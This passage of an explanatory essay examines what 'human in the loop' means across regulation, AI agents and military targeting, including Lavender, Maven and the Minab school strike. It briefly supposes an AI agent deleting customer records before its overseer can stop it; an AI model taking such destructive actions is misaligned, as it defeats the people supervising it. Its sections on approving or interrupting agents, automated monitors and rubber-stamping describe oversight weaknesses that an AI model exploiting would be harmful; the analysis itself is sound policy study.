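Singapore's framework also tells organisations how to choose among the three approaches. They should estimate how likely a wrong decision is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be, then place the decision in a two-by-two grid. The grid does not assign an approach to each cell. The only worked example is an online shop that recommends food. A bad recommendation does little harm because customers decide what to buy, so the shop can leave humans out of the loop. This holds whether the probability of harm is high or low, so the shop's choice depends only on severity.

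Two companies in the framework applied the method to harder cases. Grab, a ride-hailing company, matched more than 5,000 trips a minute. It left humans out of the loop because spending six seconds reviewing each match would take more than 500 people working without a pause, and a poor match rarely endangers anyone. Suade Labs, whose software helps banks report to regulators, kept a human in the loop because a mistake is expensive and only an expert would notice it.

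PDPC says that, besides the harm itself, organisations may consider whether they can reverse it and whether a human could realistically take part, which the regulator doubts for high-speed trading and driverless cars. This last factor can conflict with the grid. A driverless car can kill someone, so the grid would favour close human involvement, but nobody can approve each turn of the wheel. In Geneva, Singapore's diplomats made the same point about air defence. For safety-critical systems, the framework recommends that a person be able to take control with enough information to decide sensibly, or that the system shut down safely if human control is impossible.

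### The international standard

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the international standard for AI vocabulary, classifies systems by the machine's independence rather than the human's position. An automated system functions without human intervention under specified conditions. An autonomous system can change its own goal, or the domain it is meant for, without outside control or oversight. A system that works under such control is "heteronomous". By these definitions the Phalanx missile-defence gun, which the Pentagon calls autonomous, is automated however little its crew does, because it cannot change its own goal or domain.

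*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) reproduces the standard's levels of automation. They run from assistance, through partial, conditional and high automation, to full automation, in which the system performs its entire mission without external intervention. Under conditional automation, an "external agent" stands ready to take over.

The standard defines controllability as a property that lets "a human or another external agent" intervene, according to the glossary *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*. A program supervised only by another program can therefore meet this definition, but it would not fit any of the loop terms, which all begin with the word "human".

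### One loan refusal

Suppose Maria applies to her bank for a loan of £8,000, and the bank's software marks the application for refusal. The table shows four ways the bank could handle this, and the ISO/IEC column gives the nearest level for each.

| What happens to the refusal | Weapons debate | EU expert group | Singapore | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It goes out only if a loan officer presses "confirm" | In | In | In | Assistance or partial automation |
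| It goes out after 24 hours unless the officer cancels it | On | In | Over | Conditional automation |
| It goes out at once; the officer checks a sample each month and can adjust the scoring | Out | On | Out or over | Full automation |
| It goes out at once and nobody checks | Out | No term, unless someone is in command | Out | Full automation |

The vocabularies agree about who is in the loop only in the first row. In the second row, the bank has replaced approval with a veto, but under the European experts' wording it can still say it has a human in the loop.

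The third row is hard to label under Singapore's framework, though not under the others. Grab reviews its model continuously and still counts as out of the loop. Suade adjusts its model according to whether a customer minds false alarms or missed problems more, and counts as over the loop for that work. The bank's officer both reviews and adjusts the model, so either label could apply to her.

Other civilian guides add variants. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) uses "on the loop" for a nurse who disagrees with a model's assessment that a patient should not get emergency care and overrides it. Under Singapore's definitions, the classification would depend on what happens if she does nothing, which the example doesn't specify. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds a fourth level, "human control", before "in the loop", although at both levels the AI has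 to wait for a person's confirmation.

The loan also differs from a missile in the effect of delay. While a gun waits for approval, the people in a misidentified airliner stay alive, but while a bank waits, Maria has no loan, and if she needs the money by Friday, a delay may be as bad as a refusal. To protect her as approval protects the airliner's passengers, the bank would have to let the software grant loans by itself and require a person's approval only for refusals. Loop terms do not usually distinguish a human who must approve every decision from one who must approve only the harmful ones.

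None of the labels reflects the officer's workload either. If she has to confirm 300 refusals in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each, even without breaks. DLA Piper, another law firm, warns that a person can be in the loop in a governance document while in practice she has little time, information or authority, and the organisation treats the software's recommendation as the decision.

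### Article 14

The EU's AI Act of 2024 did not take up the expert group's terms, and the word "loop" does not appear in its Article 14. The article's main rule is that people must be able to oversee "high-risk" systems effectively while they are in use (DATUREX, *Art. 14 AI Act*). These systems include software that ranks job applicants or scores people for credit.

Under the article, the overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it is going wrong, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. She must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The designers would have to plan what a safe stop is, because if the bank's software stopped halfway through a batch, it might have recorded refusals that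 it had not yet sent.

Companies that build the systems have to make this oversight possible, and organisations that use them have to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority to carry it out. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. VDE, a German engineering association, adds that the builders must include constraints that the system cannot override. Under a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, people should be able to ensure that the system is used as intended and address its effects over its whole lifecycle. This resembles the expert group's "in command".

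The choice among the four arrangements for Maria's loan does not by itself settle whether the bank complies with Article 14. Confirming each refusal would not satisfy the article if the officer had only 96 seconds and no idea how the score worked. The 24-hour veto might satisfy it if the officer understood the score and had time to look. Even the monthly check might, for a small loan, if she could reverse refusals she found to be wrong. Kevin Baum and Johann Laux accordingly read the article as requiring a demanding form of on-the-loop control.

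One clause does require approval when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If EU or national law considers the second check disproportionate, it can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match is likely to do the most harm.

Loop terms have reappeared in material about the article. On the DATUREX page, an AI-generated summary above the legal text wrongly calls "human in the loop" a binding design requirement. A guideline on human oversight from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a section called "Human in/on the loop". Companies probably find it easier to pay for and document a person at a fixed point in a process than an ability to oversee.

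Hardly anyone has yet had to comply with the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May of that year, EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. A main reason was that the technical standards were late. The draft of the European standard on oversight, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is dated 30 July, three days before the original deadline. It is meant to supply terminology as well as requirements. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), defines oversight simply as human control and monitoring.

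Testing compliance will be difficult even once the standards are finished. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may show little, and experiments, which require a lot of resources because people oversee AI in many different settings. At Maria's bank, an inspector with a checklist could confirm in an afternoon that the officer has an override button and a training certificate. To learn whether her oversight works, the inspector would have to slip wrong refusals into her queue and count how many she catches.

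The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS 2025) leans towards judging oversight by its results. It calls oversight "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions, and "effective" when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Roff and Moyes had instead defined meaningful control of weapons by conditions that hold before an attack, such as accurate information and time to act. Under the EDPS definition, an officer who had accurate information and time to act but still agreed with every mistake the software made would not be exercising meaningful oversight.

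### Approving an agent's steps, or interrupting it

All these definitions assume a system that produces one decision at a time, but an AI agent makes a series of decisions. ISO/IEC defines an agent as an automated entity that responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals, which is broad enough to include a thermostat. In 2026 the word usually means a program that uses a language model to carry out a long task by itself. For example, if somebody asks it to find out why a shop's website charges some customers twice, the model chooses a step, such as opening a file, reads the result, and chooses the next step, until it determines that the task is done. Programmers call this the agent loop, and it is a feedback loop in the engineering sense.

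A person can stand in that loop by approving each step. If the repair takes 200 steps and each approval takes 15 seconds, she spends 50 minutes approving them, with too little time in between to do much else, and may stop reading long before the last one. She can instead let the agent run and interrupt it when it goes wrong. This works well against slow mistakes, like an agent spending ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of the website, but an agent can also delete the customer records in less than a second, before she can stop it.

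Coding agents usually offer both arrangements. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study Anthropic published in February 2026, examined how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving its steps in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with several hundred sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between one user message and the next), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

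Anthropic interpreted this as a move from approving individual actions to watching and stepping in, which would be a move from in the loop to on the loop. The interruptions are fairly good evidence that experienced users were still paying attention, but weaker evidence that people learn to supervise agents well, since those who reach several hundred sessions probably differ from those who give up after ten, and may set harder tasks. The agent also stopped by itself to ask questions, on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it, and none of the three loop terms covers a machine that decides when to involve the human.

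The study also estimated that 73 per cent of the actions agents took through Anthropic's developer interface had a human in the loop in some way. Anthropic had its own model judge this from records of the actions, and "in some way" could cover both a person who checked every step and one who only typed the first request.

Anthropic also reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of the permission requests they see. That rate is equally consistent with an agent that mostly proposes sensible steps and with users who have stopped reading the requests. Telling the two apart would require planting mistakes in the requests and checking whether users catch them.

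Anthropic gave the number when it introduced a mode in which a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Each risky step still needs approval, but a program gives it. In the international standard's terms, an external agent is supervising the system. In loop terms, a program now holds the "in the loop" position that the human used to hold.

### Scales that name the human's role

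Researchers have proposed new scales for AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington, names each level after what the user does. The last column applies the levels to the shop's website.

| Level | User's role | How user and agent share the work | The double charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs everything and the agent helps on request | She finds the faulty file and asks the agent to explain one line |
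| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and pass tasks back and forth | She tests the payment page while the agent searches the code |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | It asks whether to refund customers automatically |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something risky | It asks before it changes the live website |
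| 5 | Observer | The agent does not ask; the user can watch and has an emergency stop | It repairs the site while she reads the log |

The names are clearer than "in" and "on", but "approver" can mislead anyone who knows the older scales. At level 5 of the 1978 levels of automation, a person approves the computer's decision before anything happens. An agent's approver sees only the steps that somebody marked as risky beforehand. She is in the loop for changes to the live website and at most on the loop for everything else, so her protection depends on whether the list is right. Feng and his co-authors treat the level as a design choice separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent can still work for an operator.

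*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (October 2026) adapts the levels of driving automation that carmakers use into a scale for organisations' computer systems, rather than for individual users. At level 1 a human starts every script. At level 2 the system recommends actions from a fixed list and logs each recommendation, and a human decides. At level 3 it carries out actions of low or moderate importance without continuous supervision and passes anything outside its domain to people. At level 4 it also carries out highly important actions, within limits, and must follow a rule on reversibility.

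Level 3 requires the organisation to be able to handle the cases the system escalates, a condition the user's-role scale lacks. If a system takes 1,000 actions an hour and escalates 2 per cent of them, people receive 20 cases an hour. At three minutes each, these take up all of one person's time. If the system's work doubles, that person accumulates an hour of unfinished work every hour, although neither their role nor the system's level has changed.

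Of the four questions, both scales deal best with veto power, since each level specifies which steps wait for a person. They partly answer the question of timing. A user knows when the agent will ask her, and the organisational scale requires enough people to respond, but neither scale gives the observer a minimum time to stop a step. On information, the organisational scale calls for a log at level 2, while the user's-role scale mostly assumes the user can follow what the agent is doing. That assumption becomes harder to defend as the agent's turns get longer.

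Like the positions of the gun's switch, the levels do not determine who is responsible. If the agent deletes the customer records, the user counts as an observer whether or not she was reading the log.

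## 2023 to 2026: AI target recommendations in war

Officers who approve air strikes now often work from lists of possible targets that software has compiled from combined intelligence and ranked. An officer approves or rejects the targets near the top. She is in the loop because every strike needs her approval, but she may know little about a target beyond what the software shows her. Similarly, a person who approves an AI agent's riskier steps sees only the steps that somebody marked as risky beforehand.

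Military writers call this software a decision-support system. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote a definition under which such systems suggest solutions that a human expert can accept or reject. Because the software does not fire weapons, most rules on autonomous weapons do not cover it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, note that Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems but not to software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. They think these systems have received little scrutiny because officials wrongly presume that human judgment is safe as long as a person decides at the end.

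### How a building gets onto the list

The table follows a hypothetical warehouse near an enemy port. Before the war, an analyst studies it and records it in a database as a weapons store. Two years later a food company buys it. The system in the table works roughly as *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Maven, the main American one.

| Step | What the software does | Where a person enters |
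|---|---|---|
| Combine | Brings together satellite images, radar, agents' reports and old database entries | The analyst wrote "weapons store" years ago |
| Identify | Marks objects in the images and matches them to the entries | Engineers chose the examples that trained it |
| Score | Rates 3,000 sites by how likely they are to be military and how much they matter | A commander sets the priorities and the lowest score worth showing |
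| Rank | Lists the best 40, with the warehouse sixth | Staff can remove or reorder entries |
| Match | Suggests an aircraft, a bomb and a time | Planners accept or change the suggestion |
| Approve | Shows the entry, a map and the words "weapons store" | An officer says yes or no |

People are involved at every step, but "human in the loop" normally refers to the officer at the last one. She can reject the warehouse, and an internet search might give her a reason to, but nothing on her screen prompts her to search. On Sharkey's scale, she is at level 2 if she chooses among the 40 sites and at level 3 if the software shows her one at a time. Sharkey considers level 2 possibly acceptable and level 3 unacceptable, so the judgment of the same program could depend on how the screen presents the sites.

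Annett and Giordano, two researchers at the US National Defense University, argue in *Losing the Loop* (2026) that this ranking and filtering constrains human judgment before people begin to use it. They say that early surveillance systems have already narrowed the options people consider, though they give no measurements. They propose compulsory human checkpoints, outputs that people can understand, and logs that auditors can inspect. The logs would help an investigator more than the officer, who needs to know before the strike that the entry is old.

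The cut-off score for listing someone as a target can matter more than any single approval. Suppose a program scores 100,000 men in a city, of whom 2,000 are fighters. With a cut-off of 90 points, it lists 1,050 men, of whom 50 are civilians. With a cut-off of 70, it lists 3,000, of whom 1,200 are civilians. The approving officer's screen looks the same in both cases, but she would have to reject one name in 21 to correct the first list and two in five to correct the second. If nobody tells her the cut-off has moved, she will probably keep rejecting names at the old rate.

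### Lavender and the Gospel

The war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, brought AI target recommendation systems to public attention. The Israeli army has confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI, and Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army did not deny that a program called Lavender exists. Most of what outsiders know about how officers used Lavender comes from anonymous sources.

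In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published *Lavender*, an investigation reporting that the AI program of that name had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* describes two related systems from +972's reporting. Habsora, or the Gospel, picks out buildings as targets, and Where's Daddy? alerts the army when a man on Lavender's list goes home, often to his family.

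According to Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval in the first weeks to adopt the lists, without requiring them to check the underlying intelligence. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, and described the human role as a "rubber stamp". The officers reportedly knew that about 10 per cent of the names were errors, including people with only a loose connection to a militant group, and checking that a target was male could not detect such errors.

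The army disagreed, saying that the computer's output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Kahn and colleagues also think that the early reports of approvals within seconds were "likely incorrect". They rely on a Washington Post investigation of December 2024 and conclude that the way officers used Lavender reflected the confidence levels their commanders had accepted.

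This correction matters less than it seems. If commanders accepted a low level of confidence, they in effect lowered the cut-off, and the list would contain more mistakes even if officers studied each name for an hour. The dispute over how many seconds officers spent on each name is about whether anyone was likely to catch those mistakes. The army's approval records could settle it, but outsiders have not seen them.

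The reported 20 seconds per name was also a matter of policy, whereas an air defence operator has half a second because a missile is approaching. Checking 37,000 names at that rate takes one officer about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours, which 100 officers working eight-hour days could finish in 23 days. Militants do move and intelligence does go stale, as a commander might object, but these are reasons to check the intelligence rather than skip the check.

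Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, worries less about mistaken targets than about the number of lawful ones. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), he observes that the law of war permits attacks on enemy forces but never requires them, and that armies have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they could not find or strike them all. A human-led process might identify 100 targets in a year, while a computer might produce 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Even if every strike were lawful and approved by a conscientious officer, the strikes together could destroy a city.

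A human in the loop offers little protection against this, because she judges one strike at a time. Shereshevsky, with Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University, considers two ways to tighten the rule on civilian harm for strikes that software recommends. One is to presume that a strike is illegal above a fixed number of civilian deaths, and the other is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. He concedes that "high value" is hard to define and that an enemy might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians. He also leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software. The bombing of cities in the Second World War suggests that they might not, though that bombing took far more people to plan.

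### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States uses the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir and named after a Pentagon AI project. Before 2026, according to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps used it to match, with 20 people, the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said they relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

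Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral quoted in The Innovator, put the pace in the Iran war at roughly 1,000 potential targets a day and said "a human is still in the loop". Twenty people working 12 hours could give each target about 14 minutes of one person's attention, while 2,000 people could give each target 24 hours of combined attention. The real number of reviewers was probably somewhere in between, but Montgomery's statement would be true in both cases.

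On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted two American cruise missiles and 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Just Security, a law and security journal, notes that buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, a lawful target, stood on the same block.

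The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of the base, and officers at Central Command, which ran the war, had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. American responsibility and the use of outdated data are well supported, though not officially confirmed. The role of software is less certain, and published accounts of it differ.

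Writing in Semafor less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti blamed human error. His sources, mostly former officials, said the compound would have been on a list of fixed targets that the military had compiled over decades, and that people would have reviewed it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance on satellite photographs. They also missed, or failed to record, public information about the school, which was even in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can.

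Later reporting attributed a larger role to the software. Bloomberg's sources were also anonymous, but they were involved in the internal review and so were better placed to know than Semafor's. According to EconoTimes's summary of their account, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much, and work on the lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. Civilian-harm specialists, whose team had lost staff, did not assess the site.

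An analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's report that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

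These accounts mostly fit together. People created the wrong label and failed to correct it, Maven put the labelled site on the list for the first day, and people approved the list. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes this view, arguing that AI turned the faulty intelligence, which it did not necessarily create, into a decision faster and with fewer chances to verify it. The accounts disagree mainly over whether a slower process would have saved the school. Nobody had corrected the label during years of slow, human work, so a few more hours would have helped only if somebody had used them to compare recent photographs with old ones.

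Minab also reverses what happened on the Vincennes, where a sailor's guess looked like the computer's conclusion once it was typed onto a large screen. In Minab, if Bloomberg's account is right, Maven gave human reviewers a recommendation based on a human record that was years out of date. A reviewer who took that recommendation as independent confirmation of the record would have been relying on the same record twice.

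David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg's account, which describes Maven as informing a human process, is consistent with that. But human approval did not make the strike lawful. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, as the law requires. That duty applies whether a person or a program compiled the list.

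### Experiments on deference to software

Critics of target recommendations usually assume that officers will defer to the computer. Cummings's work with Tomahawk operators supports this assumption, but two recent experiments with military participants found less deference than expected.

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Each cadet looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as well tested. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university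 education, who had done the same task in 2022.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with advice from an AI | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as ignoring the AI's right answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent figures understate the bias because they include rounds in which the AI's advice was right and nobody could be misled. The estimates in the next row cover only rounds with wrong advice and adjust for age, sex and skill at the task. By either measure, the cadets were misled less than half as often as the other group.

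The last row shows what Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, rejecting a computer's advice even when it is right. If the AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, 229 refusals would mean that cadets ignored good advice nearly nine times in ten. That is implausible, because they had mostly identified the aircraft correctly already. The measure seems to count anyone who did not change an answer, including those who agreed with the AI from the start. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

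The cadets were student volunteers who identified aircraft for a tiny amount of course credit, with no lives at stake. A more important difference is that they formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, whereas an officer using Maven sees the recommendation first. The experiment therefore shows how well cadets resist a second opinion, but it provides little evidence of how well they would notice an error in the only opinion they have.

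Shereshevsky ran the other study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, reports two experiments with a close replica of a targeting system in military use. The experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave them more detailed information. The study found no evidence of automation bias.

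This is good evidence that soldiers do not trust a computer more than a colleague. But the study compares two sources of advice, so it cannot show whether participants approved too many strikes from both. Greater trust after an explanation is an improvement only if the recommendation was right. Shereshevsky calls the research a single study with clear limits.

Neither experiment reproduces months of routine. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research that found people make more automation errors when software is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 500 sound recommendations has less reason to look closely at the next one than a cadet who has seen five. In 2024 Bloomberg published data from Pentagon tests in which Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent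 of the time in bad conditions, according to Air Force Times. Those figures are probably out of date. If Maven has improved since, the officers who use it may now be more likely to miss its remaining mistakes.

The experiments also leave out the effect of orders. If +972's account is accurate, officers in Gaza approved names quickly because army policy allowed it, not because of bias. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction. They write that procedures telling staff to trust software more than it deserves would do harm, but that the senior officers who wrote the procedures would be at fault.

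People can also die when operators trust a system too little. Kahn and colleagues count the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, because the crew rejected correct data from Aegis.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Maven reportedly used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to The Intercept (2026), Anthropic's public dispute with the government began with that report. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, without the company's restrictions.

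Anthropic and the Pentagon both said they wanted humans involved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described fully autonomous weapons in a public statement as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine. He thought fully autonomous weapons might prove necessary, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

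The two descriptions sound alike but could permit different weapons. A commander who decides where and when to switch on an autonomous weapon is involved in its use, so the weapon could meet the Pentagon's description and still violate Anthropic's restriction. The parties also disagreed about who should enforce the limit. Anthropic wanted it in the contract, while the Pentagon considered its own policy and the law sufficient.

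President Trump then told federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic (Angelo, 2026, *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*), and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces still used Claude in the strikes on Iran. Albergotti says Claude scanned and summarised documents for Maven, while The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the strikes. In June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026), Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

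Anthropic's proposed restriction on weapons would not have applied to Minab, because people chose and launched the missiles. Like the directive, it covered systems that select and engage targets by themselves and left target recommendations to the judgment of the people who approved them.

The courts have ruled on the designation, but not on how much human control a strike requires. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear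 its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

### Maoz's argument and the replies

Uri Maoz, a neuroscientist who studies how people form intentions, argued in MIT Technology Review in 2026 that opaque systems make the human in the loop an illusion. He considers the debate over keeping humans in the loop a comforting distraction from what he calls an "intention gap" between what an AI system calculates and what its users understand.

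An invented case illustrates the worry. A planner asks a program for the best time to bomb an arms depot. The program gives 8 a.m. a 94 per cent chance of success and 3 a.m. an 81 per cent chance, and an officer approves 8 a.m. The program has learned that vehicles cannot leave the depot at that hour, because hundreds of workers are crowding through the gate. The officer had the right target, plenty of time and a working veto, but she would have chosen 3 a.m. if she had known the reason for the 13-point difference.

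*Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Minab came close to Maoz's scenario but relies on measuring behaviour. Testers could run the program on thousands of simulated depots and count how often it prefers the hours when civilians are present, without finding out how it represents them. Cadets in the West Point experiment gave some weight to this kind of evidence, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when they described testing as unfinished. But testers find only what they think to count, and they may not think to count workers at a gate.

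Minab is also weaker evidence for Maoz's argument than the reply suggests. According to published accounts, the mistake was in a database label, not in any hidden reasoning. Anyone with access could have read the label, and an internet search would have contradicted it.

An officer cannot see inside a human analyst's head either, so opacity alone cannot make her approval worthless. It helps if she has some other way to check. Sharma, in *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas*, retells Scharre's example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's report of incoming American missiles to be a malfunction. Petrov did not know what had gone wrong inside the system, but he doubted the report because it showed only a handful of missiles and he expected a real attack to involve hundreds. An officer who knew that depots are busiest at 8 a.m. could likewise have used her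 own knowledge to overrule a system she could not inspect.

Defenders of current practice put more weight on procedure. Global Security Review's *Why the first AI war is still a human struggle* argues that targeting remains a human process because analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders make the final decision. This accurately describes American doctrine, but in Minab people reportedly skipped or hurried some of these steps, and the approving officer could not tell from the doctrine which ones. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* attributes the danger to how people use and over-rely on the systems, which implies that better training and procedures could reduce it.

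Other writers are more pessimistic than Maoz and expect human control to fail even when the software is easy to understand. An essay in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that people inside very fast systems will approve decisions in bundles, defer too much to recommendations and keep only an illusion of control. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, argues that human oversight works less well as stakes and time pressure rise, though most policies assume the opposite. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that a human in the loop sometimes makes things worse, for example in a ship's missile defences.

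These arguments are strong for missiles and much weaker for the buildings on Maven's list. The school had been there for years by the time of the strike, and the compound beside it could not move. An army has time to let an officer compare this week's photograph with an old one before she approves such a target.

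## 2024 to 2026: the case against loop language

Many American officials say that Pentagon policy requires a human in the loop before a weapon uses lethal force. The policy has never required this. Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer and philosopher, wrote in *Providence* magazine in November 2024 that he had lost count of the conferences where an official had reassured a worried audience this way. Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, adds in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the drafters left out the phrase "human in the loop" on purpose.

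Some of these officials may have been thinking of rules of engagement, which can be stricter than department policy. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, quotes a colonel working on defences against small drones, who told reporters in 2021, "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". The colonel may have been right about his own weapons. Other people infer control from responsibility. An article in War Room quotes Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, as saying that there is always "a human responsible for the use of force". It then describes current policy as keeping a human in the loop for lethal decisions. But a human can be responsible when nobody is in the loop, like the captain who leaves the invented ship's gun on "free".

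Horowitz worries that the mistake makes officers avoid autonomous weapons that the policy allows. The public has a different reason to complain, since some people may have accepted military AI because of a promise that no policy backs.

### The nuclear exception

Chapa and Horowitz both point to one real commitment to keep a human "in the loop". The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* promises to do so for informing and carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Horowitz finds the phrase awkward even here, but thinks the destructive power of nuclear weapons arguably justifies it.

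The promise ends a paragraph about accidental and mistaken launches, and the rest of that paragraph gives it some substance. According to the review, redundant sensors would detect and identify an attack. American forces could survive a first strike, so the country does not rely on launching before enemy missiles land, and in the most plausible scenarios the president would have time to deliberate fully. These statements cover information and timing, which the phrase "in the loop" leaves out.

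Later texts turned the promise into a prohibition. DiNapoli notes that a White House framework of October 2024 barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from the same actions. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would ban the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Arms Control Today. The committee's ban is narrower because it does not mention informing the president. It also omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed. The draft would apparently still allow a president to launch on a computer's warning, at targets a computer had picked.

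### Which loop?

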